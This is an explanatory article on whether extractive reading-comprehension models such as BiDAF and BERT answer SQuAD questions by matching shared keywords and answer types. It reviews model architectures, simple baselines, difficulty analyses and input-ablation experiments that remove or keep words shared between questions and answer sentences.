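# Keyword matching in extractive reading-comprehension models, and what it means for claims that they comprehend

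## What is extractive reading comprehension, and how do BiDAF and BERT choose an answer?

Extractive reading comprehension is a task in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. A program receives a passage and a question about it, and answers by marking a span, which is an unbroken run of words in the passage. Researchers use the task to measure how well programs read, reasoning that a program that marks the right words has probably understood the text around them.

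Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, questioned that inference when the best system was within seven points of human scores. They pointed out that a model relying on superficial cues can still earn a good average score if those cues usually lead to the right answer.

*TASA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022) includes a question that a program could answer by matching keywords. According to the passage, the yearly "NFL Experience was held at the Moscone Center located in San Francisco." The question is "In what city is the Moscone Center located?" A reader who understands the sentence knows that the building is in San Francisco. A program could give the same answer by searching for "Moscone Center" and "located" and taking the nearest place name.

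Most of the experiments on this problem used two models, BiDAF from 2016 and BERT from 2018. Both are old, but they are small and open enough for people to study their internals, and their designs show fairly clearly where words shared by the question and the passage can influence the answer.

### The task as SQuAD sets it

The standard test for these models is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built from Wikipedia. They sampled 536 of the 10,000 most prominent English articles, kept the 23,215 paragraphs of at least 500 characters, and paid crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online) to write up to five questions about each paragraph. For each question, the worker highlighted the shortest piece of the paragraph that answered it. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. Four fifths of the articles went into the training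 set, and the rest into a development set and a hidden test set.

The relevant version is SQuAD 1.1, in which every question has an answer somewhere in its paragraph. Version 2.0 added questions that have none. A program trained on 1.1 therefore has to locate the answer but never has to decide whether the paragraph contains one.

Rajpurkar and colleagues tried to keep the questions from echoing the text. They reminded workers above every paragraph to avoid its words and phrases, and they blocked copying and pasting. This had some effect. In all 192 examples that the team labelled by hand, there was some difference in vocabulary or syntax between the question and the answer sentence, which is the sentence of the passage that contains the correct span. But it is hard to ask about the Moscone Center without naming it. One of the questions used to illustrate the dataset is "What causes precipitation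 to fall?", and its answer sentence contains both "precipitation" and "falls".

### Exact match and F1

SQuAD comes with two scores, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is the percentage of predicted answers that are identical to a reference answer. F1 gives credit for partial agreement. It treats the prediction and the reference as unordered collections of words and combines two fractions:

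precision = shared words ÷ words in the prediction

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the sentence above lacked the word "located", and a model marked "Moscone Center in San Francisco" where the reference is "San Francisco". Two of the five predicted words are in the reference, so precision is 2/5. Both reference words are in the prediction, so recall is 1. F1 is then 2 × 0.4 × 1 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.57, while EM is 0. If a question has several reference answers, its F1 is the highest that any of them gives. A dataset's score is the average over its questions, usually on a scale of 0 to 100.

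EM and F1 can differ substantially even for people. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one crowdworker's answer to each test question as the prediction and the other workers' answers as the references, and got 77.0 EM but 86.8 F1. Most mismatches involved inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Both scores depend only on the words marked, so two programs that choose the same span get the same credit even if they use very different methods.

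### Keyword matching, answer types and shortcuts

The shortcut in the Moscone Center example combines keyword matching and answer-type matching. Keyword matching means locating an answer through content words that the question and a sentence share, while ignoring how those words relate to each other. Answer-type matching means choosing a span because its type fits the question word, such as a date for "when" or a person for "who".

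Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, combined the two into one heuristic and gave an example where it finds the right answer. The question is "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage first mentions building activity in palaces and churches, and a later sentence lists examples with dates in brackets: Krasinski Palace (1677-1683), Wilanow Palace (1677-1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692). A reader has to connect the list with the earlier sentence about building to understand why 1688-1692 is the answer, but taking the date next to the church's name is enough to find it.

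Knowing what type of answer a question asks for reduces the number of possible answers. For example, a paragraph often contains only a few dates. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that dates and other numbers make up 19.8% of SQuAD's answers, and names of people, places and other entities another 32.6%.

Not all shared words are alike, and Cao and colleagues sort them into three kinds:

- A shared entity is a named person, place, organisation or the like that occurs in both the question and the answer sentence. Here it is "Moscone Center".
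- A shared lexical word is a noun, verb, adjective or other content word that is not part of a name. Here it is "located". Cao and colleagues also count "was", since the question has "is", another form of the same verb.
- A shared function word is a grammatical word, here "the" and "in".

Keyword matching on SQuAD would be what machine-learning researchers call a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on a dataset without the skill the dataset was meant to test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a network that was meant to categorize images by the shape of the object in them. In the training images, the object's location predicted the category just as well as its shape, and the network learned to use location. Its performance fell to the level of random guessing on test images where location no longer predicted the category. The network could not have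 learned from the training data which rule was intended, because both rules gave the right answers. Similarly, the date beside St. Kazimierz Church is the right answer whether a model finds it by matching keywords or by understanding the passage.

### BiDAF

*Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) introduced BiDAF, a network with about 2.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers). BiDAF scored 68.0 EM and 77.3 F1 on the SQuAD test set.

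BiDAF first turns each word into two vectors, or lists of numbers. One comes from GloVe, a ready-made table in which words with similar uses have similar vectors. The other comes from a small network that processes the word's letters, which helps with rare words and names. BiDAF then joins the two and blends them into a single vector. At this stage the vector depends only on the word itself, so "Moscone" has the same vector in the question and the passage.

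Next, a recurrent layer processes the text one word at a time, keeping a running record of the words so far. BiDAF runs it both forwards and backwards. The layer produces a vector h(t) for the word at position t in the passage and a vector u(j) for the word at position j in the question, and these vectors now also depend on the neighbouring words. Seo and colleagues checked which passage words lay closest to a given question word before and after this layer. Before it, the closest words to "When" included "when", "After" and "he". After it, they were mostly years, such as 1945, 1991 and 1971. "Where" had moved close to "Rotterdam" and "area", and "Who" close to "John" and "Thomas". So the vectors already contain information that answer-type matching can use before the model compares the question with the passage. The closest word to "Seahawks" was still "Seahawks", followed by other football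 teams.

Then comes the comparison. For every pair of a passage word and a question word, BiDAF computes a similarity score:

s(t, j) = w · [h(t) ; u(j) ; h(t) ∘ u(j)]

The semicolons join vectors end to end, the sign ∘ multiplies two vectors number by number, and w is a list of weights the model learns in training. The result is a grid of scores with a row for each passage word and a column for each question word.

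BiDAF uses the grid in both directions, hence its name. For each passage word, it uses the softmax function to turn the row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, then takes the weighted average of the question vectors. This gives each passage word a summary of the part of the question most relevant to it. In the other direction, BiDAF takes the highest score in each row, turns these scores into weights over the passage, and takes one weighted average of the passage vectors. The words that most closely resemble something in the question count most in this average.

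Each passage word now has its own vector and these comparisons. Two more recurrent layers run over the whole sequence, so a strong match at "Moscone Center" can affect the numbers at "San Francisco" a few words later. The output layer then gives every position one probability of being the start of the answer and another of being the end. The model chooses the start and end whose probabilities have the highest product, provided the end does not come before the start. Training adjusts all the weights to make the correct start and end more probable.

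Identical words can gain their advantage in the last part of the similarity formula, the product term. If h(t) and u(j) are nearly the same vector, nearly all the numbers in their product are non-negative, because each is close to a square, and positive weights in w will turn them into a high score. The formula does not force this, since training could settle on other weights. Seo and colleagues also tried a version without the product term, in which the score is just one amount for the passage word plus another for the question word. The passage word's amount is the same in every column of its row, so it cancels out in the softmax, and every passage word gets the same summary of the question whether or not it occurs in the question. This version's F1 on the development set was 69.7, against 77.3 for the full model.

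Comparing words pair by pair accounts for those seven or eight points. Not all of the gain comes from identical words, because the comparison also helps with synonyms, and with "Paris" when the question asks for a city. For names, though, Seo and colleagues reported that entities in the question typically attend to (put most of their weight on) the same entities in the passage, which they said helps locate possible answers.

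Weissenborn and colleagues tested a simpler model, a plain recurrent reader with no grid of comparisons. When they added a yes-or-no input for each passage word, marking whether it occurs in the question, F1 on the development set rose from 58.2 to 71.8. They argued that a network without this input has to keep track of everything in the passage in case the question is about it, whereas a network with it can concentrate on the text around the flagged words. If they are right, the flag helps the model find the relevant part of the passage, but it remains unclear how much the model does with the words there.

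### BERT

BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is trained on ordinary text before it is trained on questions, and it has no separate stage for comparing the question with the passage. The smaller version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and the larger has 24 layers and 340 million.

The first phase, pretraining, uses about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia and consists of two tasks. In one, the training program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces most of them with a blank, and BERT predicts the originals from the text on both sides. In the other, BERT receives two stretches of text and predicts whether the second follows the first in the source, as it does half the time.

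Devlin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for SQuAD, which means they trained it further on the dataset's questions. The input is a single sequence made up of the question, a separator, and the passage. Each token starts as the sum of three vectors, which represent the token itself, its position, and whether it belongs to the question or the passage. In every layer, the model compares each token with all the others. It transforms both tokens' vectors with learned weights, then takes their dot product (multiplies them number by number and adds up the results). Softmax turns the dot products into attention weights, and the model uses these to update each token with a weighted average of information from the others. Each layer runs several of these comparisons in parallel, called attention heads, with different learned weights. Because the question and passage are in the same sequence,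 any layer can use information from "Moscone" in one to update "Moscone" in the other.

The answer step is very simple. Fine-tuning adds just two new vectors, a start vector S and an end vector E. If T(i) is the final vector of the token at position i, the probability that the answer starts there is

P(i) = exp(S · T(i)) ÷ Σ exp(S · T(k))

where the sum runs over all positions k in the paragraph. The formula for the end is the same with E in place of S. A span from i to j has the score S · T(i) + E · T(j), and the model returns the highest-scoring span in which j is not before i. The smaller BERT reached 88.5 F1 on the development set, and a combination of several large ones reached 93.2 on the test set, two points above the human figure on the leaderboard. With so little machinery at the end, whatever the model does to relate the question to the passage has to happen in the layers below.

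Identical words have a head start there as well. Two occurrences of one token begin with the same token vector and differ only in the position and segment parts, so a head can easily learn weights that give them a large dot product. Such heads exist. KDnuggets' *Deconstructing BERT* (2019) shows one in which the word "store" in the second of two sentences directs most of its attention to "store" in the first, and suggests that this would be useful for judging whether two sentences belong together. (That exercise matters little for SQuAD, as it happens. When Devlin and colleagues left it out of pretraining, F1 dropped by only 0.6.)

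*What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found other heads that link words to the words they depend on grammatically, even though nobody had trained BERT on grammar. For many relations, though, these heads did only slightly better than a simple baseline. Both designs make keyword matching easy to learn, but neither limits a model to it, so we can't tell from the architecture alone which of these abilities a trained model uses on a SQuAD question.

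### Inside a trained BERT

Two studies followed a fine-tuned BERT layer by layer. Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, estimated how much each passage word contributed to the predicted answer at each layer. Their method, integrated gradients, scales a word's vector from zero to its actual value and adds up how strongly the prediction responds along the way. They took the five most influential words in each layer and sorted them.

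| Share of the five most influential words (SQuAD) | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Words that also occur in the question | 22.9% | 12.0% |
| Words of the answer | 27.0% | 34.6% |
| Words within five places of the answer | 9.5% | 13.7% |

The decline in question words is not smooth (they climb back to 18.9% in the ninth layer), but overall, influence shifts from the words that the passage and question share towards the answer and its surroundings. Keyword matching would produce this pattern, but so would a careful person who scans for the relevant line and then reads it properly, so the pattern by itself does not favour either account.

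For "how many" and "how much" questions, Ramnath and colleagues found that the share of a passage's numbers that ranked among the five most influential words grew from 5.6% in the first layer to 15.5% in the last. In one example they examined closely, the later layers gave weight to numbers irrelevant to the question. This looks like answer-type matching, but the model got 87.35% of these questions exactly right, so it must have had some way to tell the right number from the others. Ramnath and colleagues could not find the layer where this happened in the example they examined.

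van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, projected the token vectors of selected examples onto a plane and looked at which ones lay together. They describe four phases: words group by topic, then entities group with their mentions and attributes, then the question's words move next to those of the relevant sentence, and finally the answer separates from the rest. Their SQuAD example asks for a common punishment in the UK and Ireland, and the answer sentence calls detention one of the most common punishments in schools in a list of countries that includes both. Van Aken and colleagues note that word matching, plus recognising the entities, is enough to solve it.

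They did the same with bAbI, a set of artificial puzzles in very simple English, where matching words is not enough. Answering "What is Emily afraid of?" requires combining the statements that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of cats, and the passage also says that sheep are afraid of wolves and mice are afraid of sheep. After fine-tuning, BERT scored 93.4 on bAbI, and most of its errors were on puzzles about positions and directions, not deductions like this one. So the same network can learn to use relations between words when the training data leave it no easier way to answer. In one of the SQuAD errors they traced, the model linked the question's words to the wrong sentence in the matching phase and took its answer, "lectures", from there. In errors like this, where the model is fairly confident, the phases look much as they do for a correct answer, but are centred on the wrong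 one.

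## How far does word matching get on its own?

Before asking whether trained models match keywords, we can check how many SQuAD questions a program could answer that way. For example, one SQuAD question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" Its passage is three sentences from the Wikipedia article on the inventor Nikola Tesla. The first begins "In January 1880, two of Tesla's uncles" and is about the money they raised "to help him leave Gospić for Prague where he was to study". The second is about why he could not enroll at the university, and the third is about the lectures he attended there anyway.

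The question has four content words: "city", "Tesla", "move" and "1880". The first sentence contains two of them ("Tesla" and "1880"), the second none, and the third one ("Tesla"). Counting shared words therefore picks out the first sentence, which contains the answer. The word "city" then narrows the candidates to Gospić and Prague. Gospić is closer than Prague to both "Tesla" and "1880", so a program that chose the nearest place name would get the question wrong. To choose Prague, a reader has to know what it means to leave one place for another.

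Another question about the same passage, "Which university did Tesla audit in 1880?", shares two content words with the first sentence and two with the third, but only one with the second, which contains the answer. Counting shared words therefore fails to find the right sentence, but the question can still be answered because the passage names only one university.

### Simple systems and their scores

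When Rajpurkar and colleagues released SQuAD, they tested a sliding-window baseline, a simple system for comparison that matches words in the question with words in the passage. It treats the grammatical phrases in the passage as candidate answers. For each candidate, it counts the words and word pairs that the rest of the sentence shares with the question. It keeps the candidates with the highest count and chooses among them by comparing the question with a window of words that moves along the text. The baseline scored 20.2 F1 on the development set, compared with 4.1 for random guessing.

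That is a poor result, and the Tesla passage suggests why. Word matching finds a sentence that contains "enough money", "Gospić" and "Prague", but the baseline doesn't use the fact that the question asks for a city.

Counting shared words does much better at finding the sentence that contains the answer. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) counted how often the question's words occur in each sentence, ignoring function words and word endings. For 76.3% of the questions in SQuAD's development set, the answer was in the sentence with the highest count. The passages have about five sentences on average, so a random choice would be right about a fifth of the time.

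Trained models find the correct sentence more often than that, and most of their errors come from choosing the wrong words within it. *Comparative Analysis of Neural QA models on SQuAD* (2018) reports that BiDAF chose a span in the correct sentence 91% of the time but matched a reference answer exactly only 68% of the time. Some of the difference is trivial, since BiDAF often marked a few words too many or too few. Other errors look like the choice between Gospić and Prague. When asked to name a luxury division of Toyota, one model marked "Acura, Lexus and Infiniti", the passage's full list of brands for Honda, Toyota and Nissan.

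Rajpurkar and colleagues also built a stronger baseline, a logistic regression that scores each candidate answer by adding up weighted features. It reached 51.0 F1. Most of its 180 million features either pair a particular question word with a word near the candidate or describe the grammatical path from a shared word to the candidate. Removing these two groups lowered F1 to 35.8, while removing the features that measure how many words the question and sentence share lowered it only to 48.1. Shared words may matter more than that small drop suggests, because the grammatical paths start from them too. But the system was using how those words relate to the answer, which keyword matching ignores.

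Weissenborn and colleagues came closer to testing the shortcut itself. Their bag-of-words model adds two scores for every span of up to ten words. The first measures how well the span and the words around it fit the type of answer the question asks for, such as "who" or, in the Tesla example, "city". The second depends on how many question words, or words with similar vectors, occur within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side of the span. The model has almost no information about word order, yet it scored 56.2 F1, higher than the logistic regression.

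FastQA, their main model, can also use word order. It takes the plain recurrent reader described earlier, including its yes-or-no flag, and adds letter-based word vectors like BiDAF's and a graded version of the flag, which gives more weight to words that are rare in the passage. Even without a grid of comparisons, it scored 77.1 F1 on the hidden test set, practically the same as BiDAF's 77.3.

| System | What it can use | F1 (development set) |
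|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Nothing | 4.1 |
| Sliding window | Shared words | 20.2 |
| Logistic regression | Shared words, answer type, grammar | 51.0 |
| Bag-of-words model | Answer type, question words nearby | 56.2 |
| FastQA | The same, plus word order | 76.3 |
| BiDAF | Word-by-word comparison, word order | 77.3 |
| People | | 90.5 |

Keyword matching and answer-type matching together thus earn a little over half of the available score. FastQA scores twenty points higher because its network can combine words, though it may use that ability mainly to apply the same heuristic more skilfully. Weissenborn and colleagues thought so after reading a sample of its answers. They judged that the heuristic covered 44 of 50 correct answers and directly caused 35 of 55 errors.

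The 35 mistakes are better evidence than the 44 correct answers, because someone who understood the passages would also have given the correct answers but would have had no reason to make the mistakes. For example, FastQA got wrong a question about the date of the record low temperature in Fresno. The passage gives July 8, 1905 for the record high and January 6, 1913 for the record low. Both dates are the right type of answer, and both appear near "Fresno" and "record".

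### Easy and hard questions

Sugawara and colleagues used the two parts of the shortcut to sort the questions in 12 datasets into easy and hard. To test for answer-type matching, they gave BiDAF only the first two words of each question. To test for keyword matching, they checked whether the answer was in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. They called a question hard if BiDAF scored zero from the two words and the answer was in some other sentence, and easy otherwise.

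In SQuAD, about 1,660 of the 10,570 development questions (15.7%) were hard. BiDAF scored 45.2 F1 on these and 77.2 on the whole set, which implies about 83 on the easy ones. The definition produces part of this gap, because any question that BiDAF could partly answer from two words of the question counted as easy, and BiDAF was likely to do well on such questions when it saw every word.

A split by sentence alone avoids that problem. BiDAF scored 80.6 F1 when the answer was in the most similar sentence and 66.4 when it was not. A program that only counted matching words would score far lower on the second group, because it would always choose the wrong sentence. BiDAF must often have found the answer some other way. In some cases the answer type would have been enough, as with Tesla's university.

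The team also labelled 30 SQuAD questions from each subset by hand, without knowing which subset they came from. They set aside questions that were ambiguous or had only one possible answer. Matching words was enough for 13 of the remaining 22 easy questions and 5 of the 23 hard ones, while 5 easy and 11 hard questions needed background knowledge. The samples are small, but the difference is large. Still, 9 of the 22 easy questions required more than word matching.

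### Questions that every model gets right

Rondeau and Hazen (2018), in *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, looked for measurable features that separated the questions six models all got exactly right, 55.6% of the development set, from the rest. The models were single and combined versions of BiDAF and two similar networks. Rondeau and Hazen were wary of reading a few errors and explaining each by what a person would find difficult about it, because the same difficulty might be just as common among the correct answers.

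They rated each feature on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. All their readability measures together scored 0.54, barely better than chance. The number of question words within ten words of the answer scored 0.60, and 0.70 when they compared the questions that all six models got right with the 4.1% that no model got even partly right.

Answer type mattered as well. All six models were right on 83% of the questions whose answer was a date, but on only 44% of those whose answer was not a named entity, date or number. All six were also right less often when the passage contained more entities of the same type as the answer.

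Rondeau and Hazen inferred from this that the models work out what type of answer the question needs, find the spans of that type, and return the one with the most words from the question nearby. This strategy accounts for some odd mistakes. For example, the answer to "When will Roman numerals be used again to denote the Super Bowl number?" is "Super Bowl LI", but all six models chose the only date in the passage, which was the date of the announcement.

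Still, all the features together reached only 0.71, which leaves much unexplained. Rondeau and Hazen doubted that the networks literally carry out these steps and pointed out that their measures were crude. The measures did not, for example, count a plural as matching its singular.

### Lexical overlap and difficulty

If models rely on shared words, they should find questions harder when fewer of the words also appear in the passage. Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need Common Sense Knowledge?*, using both sizes of BERT and an older network on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions. They measured how similar each question's vocabulary was to the passage's, giving rare words more weight.

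Answerable questions got harder as their similarity to the passage fell, and *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge* (2022) reports the same. Unanswerable questions, however, got easier. This reversal rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that unfamiliar wording makes questions harder in general. A model that treats shared words as a sign of an answer would produce this reversal, because it would miss answers in different wording and find answers that aren't there when the wording is similar. But a question that shares few words with the passage may also be plainly off topic, which would make it easy for people to reject too. Kwon and colleagues tested only models, so we don't know how much of the reversal people would show.

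Similarity to the whole passage is also a rough measure. Among the answerable questions with low similarity, Kwon and colleagues found 531 that all three models got right and 281 that all three got wrong. They sampled 100 from each group. Of the questions the models got right, 65% needed neither synonyms nor common sense, so their wording was close to the answer sentence even though they shared little with the passage as a whole. Of the questions the models got wrong, 57% needed common-sense knowledge. Low overlap and the need for knowledge tend to occur together, so a correlation cannot separate their effects.

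Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021), in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, compared BERT's scores on low-overlap questions in SQuAD 1.1 with its scores on the rest. They counted a question as low-overlap if at most 30% of its words, including function words, appeared in the passage. On their development set, the smaller BERT scored 81.1 F1 on low-overlap questions and 88.4 on the rest, and the larger BERT scored 87.7 and 93.2. On their test set, the gaps were only 2.8 and 2.0 points.

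One of their examples shows what can go wrong. The question is about the year in which Foxconn's Chinese employees killed themselves. The passage dates this to 2010, in a sentence about workers who "committed suicide", and later mentions that "Another employee killed himself in 2009". BERT answered 2009. But such failures were the exception, and a model that scores above 80 on low-overlap questions is clearly not lost without a close match in wording. (A single shared name may be enough to find the sentence, though, and "Foxconn" is in the passage too.)

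A fairer comparison would use two wordings of the same question. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) describes a dataset for this comparison, in which annotators rewrote low-overlap questions from SQuAD 2.0 to use more of the passage's words while keeping the meaning. The conclusion in its title fits the smaller gaps that Shinoda and colleagues found for the larger BERT.

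### Why the questions repeat the passage

Low-overlap questions are rare in SQuAD. The averages that Shinoda and colleagues report imply that these questions make up about 5% of one set and 7% of the other, even though the question writers were told to use their own words.

The question writers had about four minutes to read a paragraph, write five questions about it and mark the answers. Rondeau and Hazen suggest that the quickest way to do this is to find a sentence that states a fact and turn it into a question, especially when the passage is hard to follow. They based this on their own attempts at writing questions and could not confirm it by experiment, but some questions look very much as if they were written this way. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) cites a geology question that begins "Finding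 what helps to determine". The answer sentence begins "Finding the key bed in these situations may help determine", and the rest of the question follows it almost word for word, so it can be answered without knowing what a key bed is.

Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *TyDi QA*, give the same explanation in terms of priming, the tendency of people who have just read a text to reuse its words and grammar. For their dataset, they showed question writers only the first 100 characters of an article and asked for questions that this snippet did not answer. They also observed that by 2020 models had mostly solved the datasets whose writers saw the answer, such as SQuAD, while those whose writers did not see it remained largely unsolved.

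Other differences between datasets make that comparison less clear. In NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories, the question writers worked from headlines, and Sugawara and colleagues found the answer in the sentence most similar to the question only 46.3% of the time, compared with 76.3% for SQuAD. But the stories have about 30 sentences, so another sentence has many more chances to match better, and 46.3% is still many times the rate of a random choice. Hiding the text from the writers also does not remove all the overlap. Someone still has to find a passage for each question, and Rondeau and Hazen warn that a keyword search will favour passages that repeat the question's words.

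## What happens when the shared words are removed, or when only they are kept?

Correlations between lexical overlap and scores cannot show which words a model used, but researchers can test this by keeping the question fixed and changing the passage. This is a form of input ablation, which means deleting, keeping or scrambling chosen parts of a model's input and measuring how much the output changes. The method is still in use. For example, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests whether a language model's answer changes when a hint is deleted from its input.

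Cao and colleagues applied input ablation to the words that a SQuAD question shares with its answer sentence. They trained BiDAF and the smaller BERT on the unaltered SQuAD 1.1 training set, then tested them on development set passages altered in this way.

### Altering the answer sentence

In most conditions, Cao and colleagues changed only the answer sentence and left the rest of the passage intact. They either removed one kind of shared word or removed everything except that kind. They always kept the answer itself, since a model can only mark words that are there. This is what they did to the answer sentence for "In what city is the Moscone Center located?":

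| Condition | Answer sentence |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | The annual NFL Experience was held at the Moscone Center located in San Francisco. |
| Without shared entities | The annual NFL Experience was held at the located in San Francisco. |
| Only shared entities | Moscone Center San Francisco. |
| Without shared lexical words | The annual NFL Experience held at the Moscone Center in San Francisco. |
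| Only shared lexical words | Was located San Francisco. |
| Without shared function words | The annual NFL Experience was held at Moscone Center located San Francisco. |
| Only shared function words | The in San Francisco. |

Cao and colleagues tested two further conditions. In one, the passage was just the complete answer sentence. In the other, it was just the shared lexical words and the answer, in random order.

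The table below shows how each change affected the scores. The top row gives the scores on unaltered passages, and the other rows give the difference from those scores in points.

| Condition | BERT EM | BERT F1 | BiDAF EM | BiDAF F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered passage | 80.91 | 88.23 | 65.72 | 75.97 |
| Answer sentence alone | +2.79 | +2.87 | +3.27 | +4.37 |
| Without shared entities | −5.39 | −4.17 | −4.84 | −6.27 |
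| Only shared entities | −23.42 | −15.90 | −26.75 | −18.03 |
| Without shared lexical words | −18.62 | −16.71 | −24.43 | −24.46 |
| Only shared lexical words | −5.27 | −1.81 | +0.86 | +4.28 |
| Only shared lexical words, best of several random orders | +4.07 | +2.94 | +10.68 | +10.46 |
| Without shared function words | −5.20 | −3.18 | −5.42 | −3.55 |
| Only shared function words | −24.08 | −22.34 | −22.24 | −22.72 |

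Most surprisingly, BERT lost less than two points of F1 on fragments like "Was located San Francisco", and BiDAF did better on them than on the original sentences. Cao and colleagues concluded that both models can answer from the shared lexical words alone, in any order and without context such as entities. They also concluded that the models rely mainly on keyword matching and make almost no use of the rest of the passage.

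They contrasted the small change when they kept lexical words with a drop of 30% to 60% when they kept other words. The contrast in their results is smaller. The largest relative fall is 41%, in BiDAF's EM when only shared entities remain, and F1 falls by 18% to 30%.

### Why short fragments are easy

BERT still scored 65.9 F1, three quarters of its normal score, when the answer sentence was replaced with a fragment like "The in San Francisco", which contains neither the name of the building nor the word "located". BiDAF scored 53.3. To answer correctly, the models had to select text from these fragments over text from the other sentences. Matching the answer type may often have been enough, for instance when the fragment contained the only city in the passage.

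Scores depend heavily on whether the answer is kept in the passage. *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2019) reports a score of 17.4 on SQuAD 1.1 when only function words were kept throughout the passage, which also removed the words of most answers.

Having few other words around the answer also seems to help BiDAF. Its F1 fell by 24.46 points when the shared lexical words were removed. It fell slightly less, by 22.72 points, when only the shared function words were kept, even though this removes the same lexical words and nearly everything else in the sentence. Presumably there were fewer wrong words left to mark as the answer. BiDAF's EM scores follow the same pattern, but BERT's scores do not.

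F1 makes the fragments look even easier because it gives credit for partly correct answers. If the answer is "San Francisco", a model that marks all of "Was located San Francisco" gets an F1 of 0.67 without separating the answer from the other words, though its EM is 0. When only the shared lexical words remained, BERT lost 5.27 points of EM, nearly three times its loss in F1, and BiDAF gained 4.28 points of F1 but only 0.86 of EM.

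Shared lexical words helped both models. BERT's F1 was 20.5 points higher on fragments with shared lexical words than on those with shared function words, and BiDAF's was 27.0 points higher. Shared entities added only 6.4 points for BERT and 4.7 for BiDAF. We can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the match with the question, because Cao and colleagues did not test the answer by itself, or the answer with content words that the question lacks, such as "annual held San Francisco".

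They described the altered texts as unreadable and hard for people to interpret, but did not test people on them. Someone who knew that the passage had to contain the answer might well choose San Francisco from "Was located San Francisco". The models were in a similar position because they could not reject a passage as nonsense. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) describes models that could. Their training included scrambled texts labelled as invalid, and afterwards they no longer gave the original answer to most scrambled inputs. Models of this kind can therefore learn to recognise scrambled text when trained to do so.

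### What the models can do without the shared words

Without the shared lexical words, BERT's F1 fell to about 71.5 and BiDAF's to 51.5. That is a large loss, but BERT still did much better than the 56.2 that Weissenborn and colleagues' bag-of-words model scored on intact passages. BERT must have had other ways to find the answer, and it could still use shared entities, the answer type and words similar in meaning to those in the question. Sometimes the remaining text was also clear enough for anyone to answer from, as with "held at the Moscone Center in San Francisco" in the Moscone Center question.

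For other questions, the deleted words are essential. Deleting "record" and "low" from the text about Fresno's record low temperature, for example, would leave a careful reader unsure which of the two dates in the passage answers the question. A model that understood the passage would lose points on such questions too, so part of the 16.7-point drop comes from removing information that any reader would need.

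Deleting a word from one sentence can also make another sentence look more relevant. If "Tesla" were deleted from the answer sentence about the move to Prague, the name would remain only in a sentence that does not contain the answer. This would mislead a program that matches keywords, but it could also mislead a person.

Removing shared entities lowered scores by 4.17 points for BERT and 6.27 for BiDAF, much less than removing shared lexical words did. These losses are averages over all questions, including those with no shared entity, which are unchanged in this condition. Cao and colleagues do not say how many questions have a shared entity. If half did, BERT's average loss on those questions would be 8.3 points. If a quarter did, it would be 16.7, the same as its average loss from removing shared lexical words, though that average also includes questions with no such words to remove.

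Other counts of shared words in SQuAD do not settle this, because they combine names with other content words:

- Du, Shao and Cardie (2017), in *Learning to Ask*, found that about 6.67% of questions had no word in common with the answer sentence apart from very common words such as "the". They attributed most of these cases to errors in the recorded position of the answer.
- *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) reports that questions and passages in SQuAD overlap by 49% on average when only content words count.

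In the appendix to their study, Cao and colleagues report attacking BERT and BiDAF by rewriting SQuAD passages. They could not replace any shared lexical words in 40.9% of the altered samples for BERT and 36.3% for BiDAF, and they say one reason may be that there were no such words to replace. Since both models had the same questions, that can't be the only reason.

A small loss from removing entities is also compatible with keyword matching. The name of an article's subject often occurs in several sentences of a paragraph, as "Tesla" does, so it does little to identify the right sentence. A verb or an unusual noun may be more useful.

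The two kinds of shared word may also substitute for each other. If "Moscone Center" and "located" each lead a model to the right sentence, removing either one does little harm as long as the other remains. Cao and colleagues did not test this by removing both and leaving the rest of the sentence in place. If the two losses simply added up, BERT would score about 67.4 F1 on such a test. A much lower score would mean that each kind had been making up for the loss of the other, and a score near 67 would mean that BERT has some further way of finding answers. The fragments with only function words are a poor substitute for this test because they lack nearly everything else in addition to both kinds of shared word.

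### The other sentences in the passage

Both models did better when the passage consisted of the answer sentence alone. This suggests that the other sentences sometimes mislead the models, which fits the finding in *Comparative Analysis of Neural QA models on SQuAD* that BiDAF chose a span in the wrong sentence for about 9% of the questions. It can't make that mistake when there is only one sentence to choose from. Cao and colleagues took the improvement as evidence that the models almost ignore the other sentences, but deleting text that a model ignores should leave its score unchanged.

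The other sentences may also help on some questions without raising the overall score. In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) trained one version of a model on whole SQuAD paragraphs and another on answer sentences alone. The single-sentence version scored higher, 85.1 F1 against 83.1, but it correctly answered only 93% of the questions that the whole-paragraph version got exactly right. Some of the other 7% may have needed the missing text, although two separately trained models would disagree on some questions anyway.

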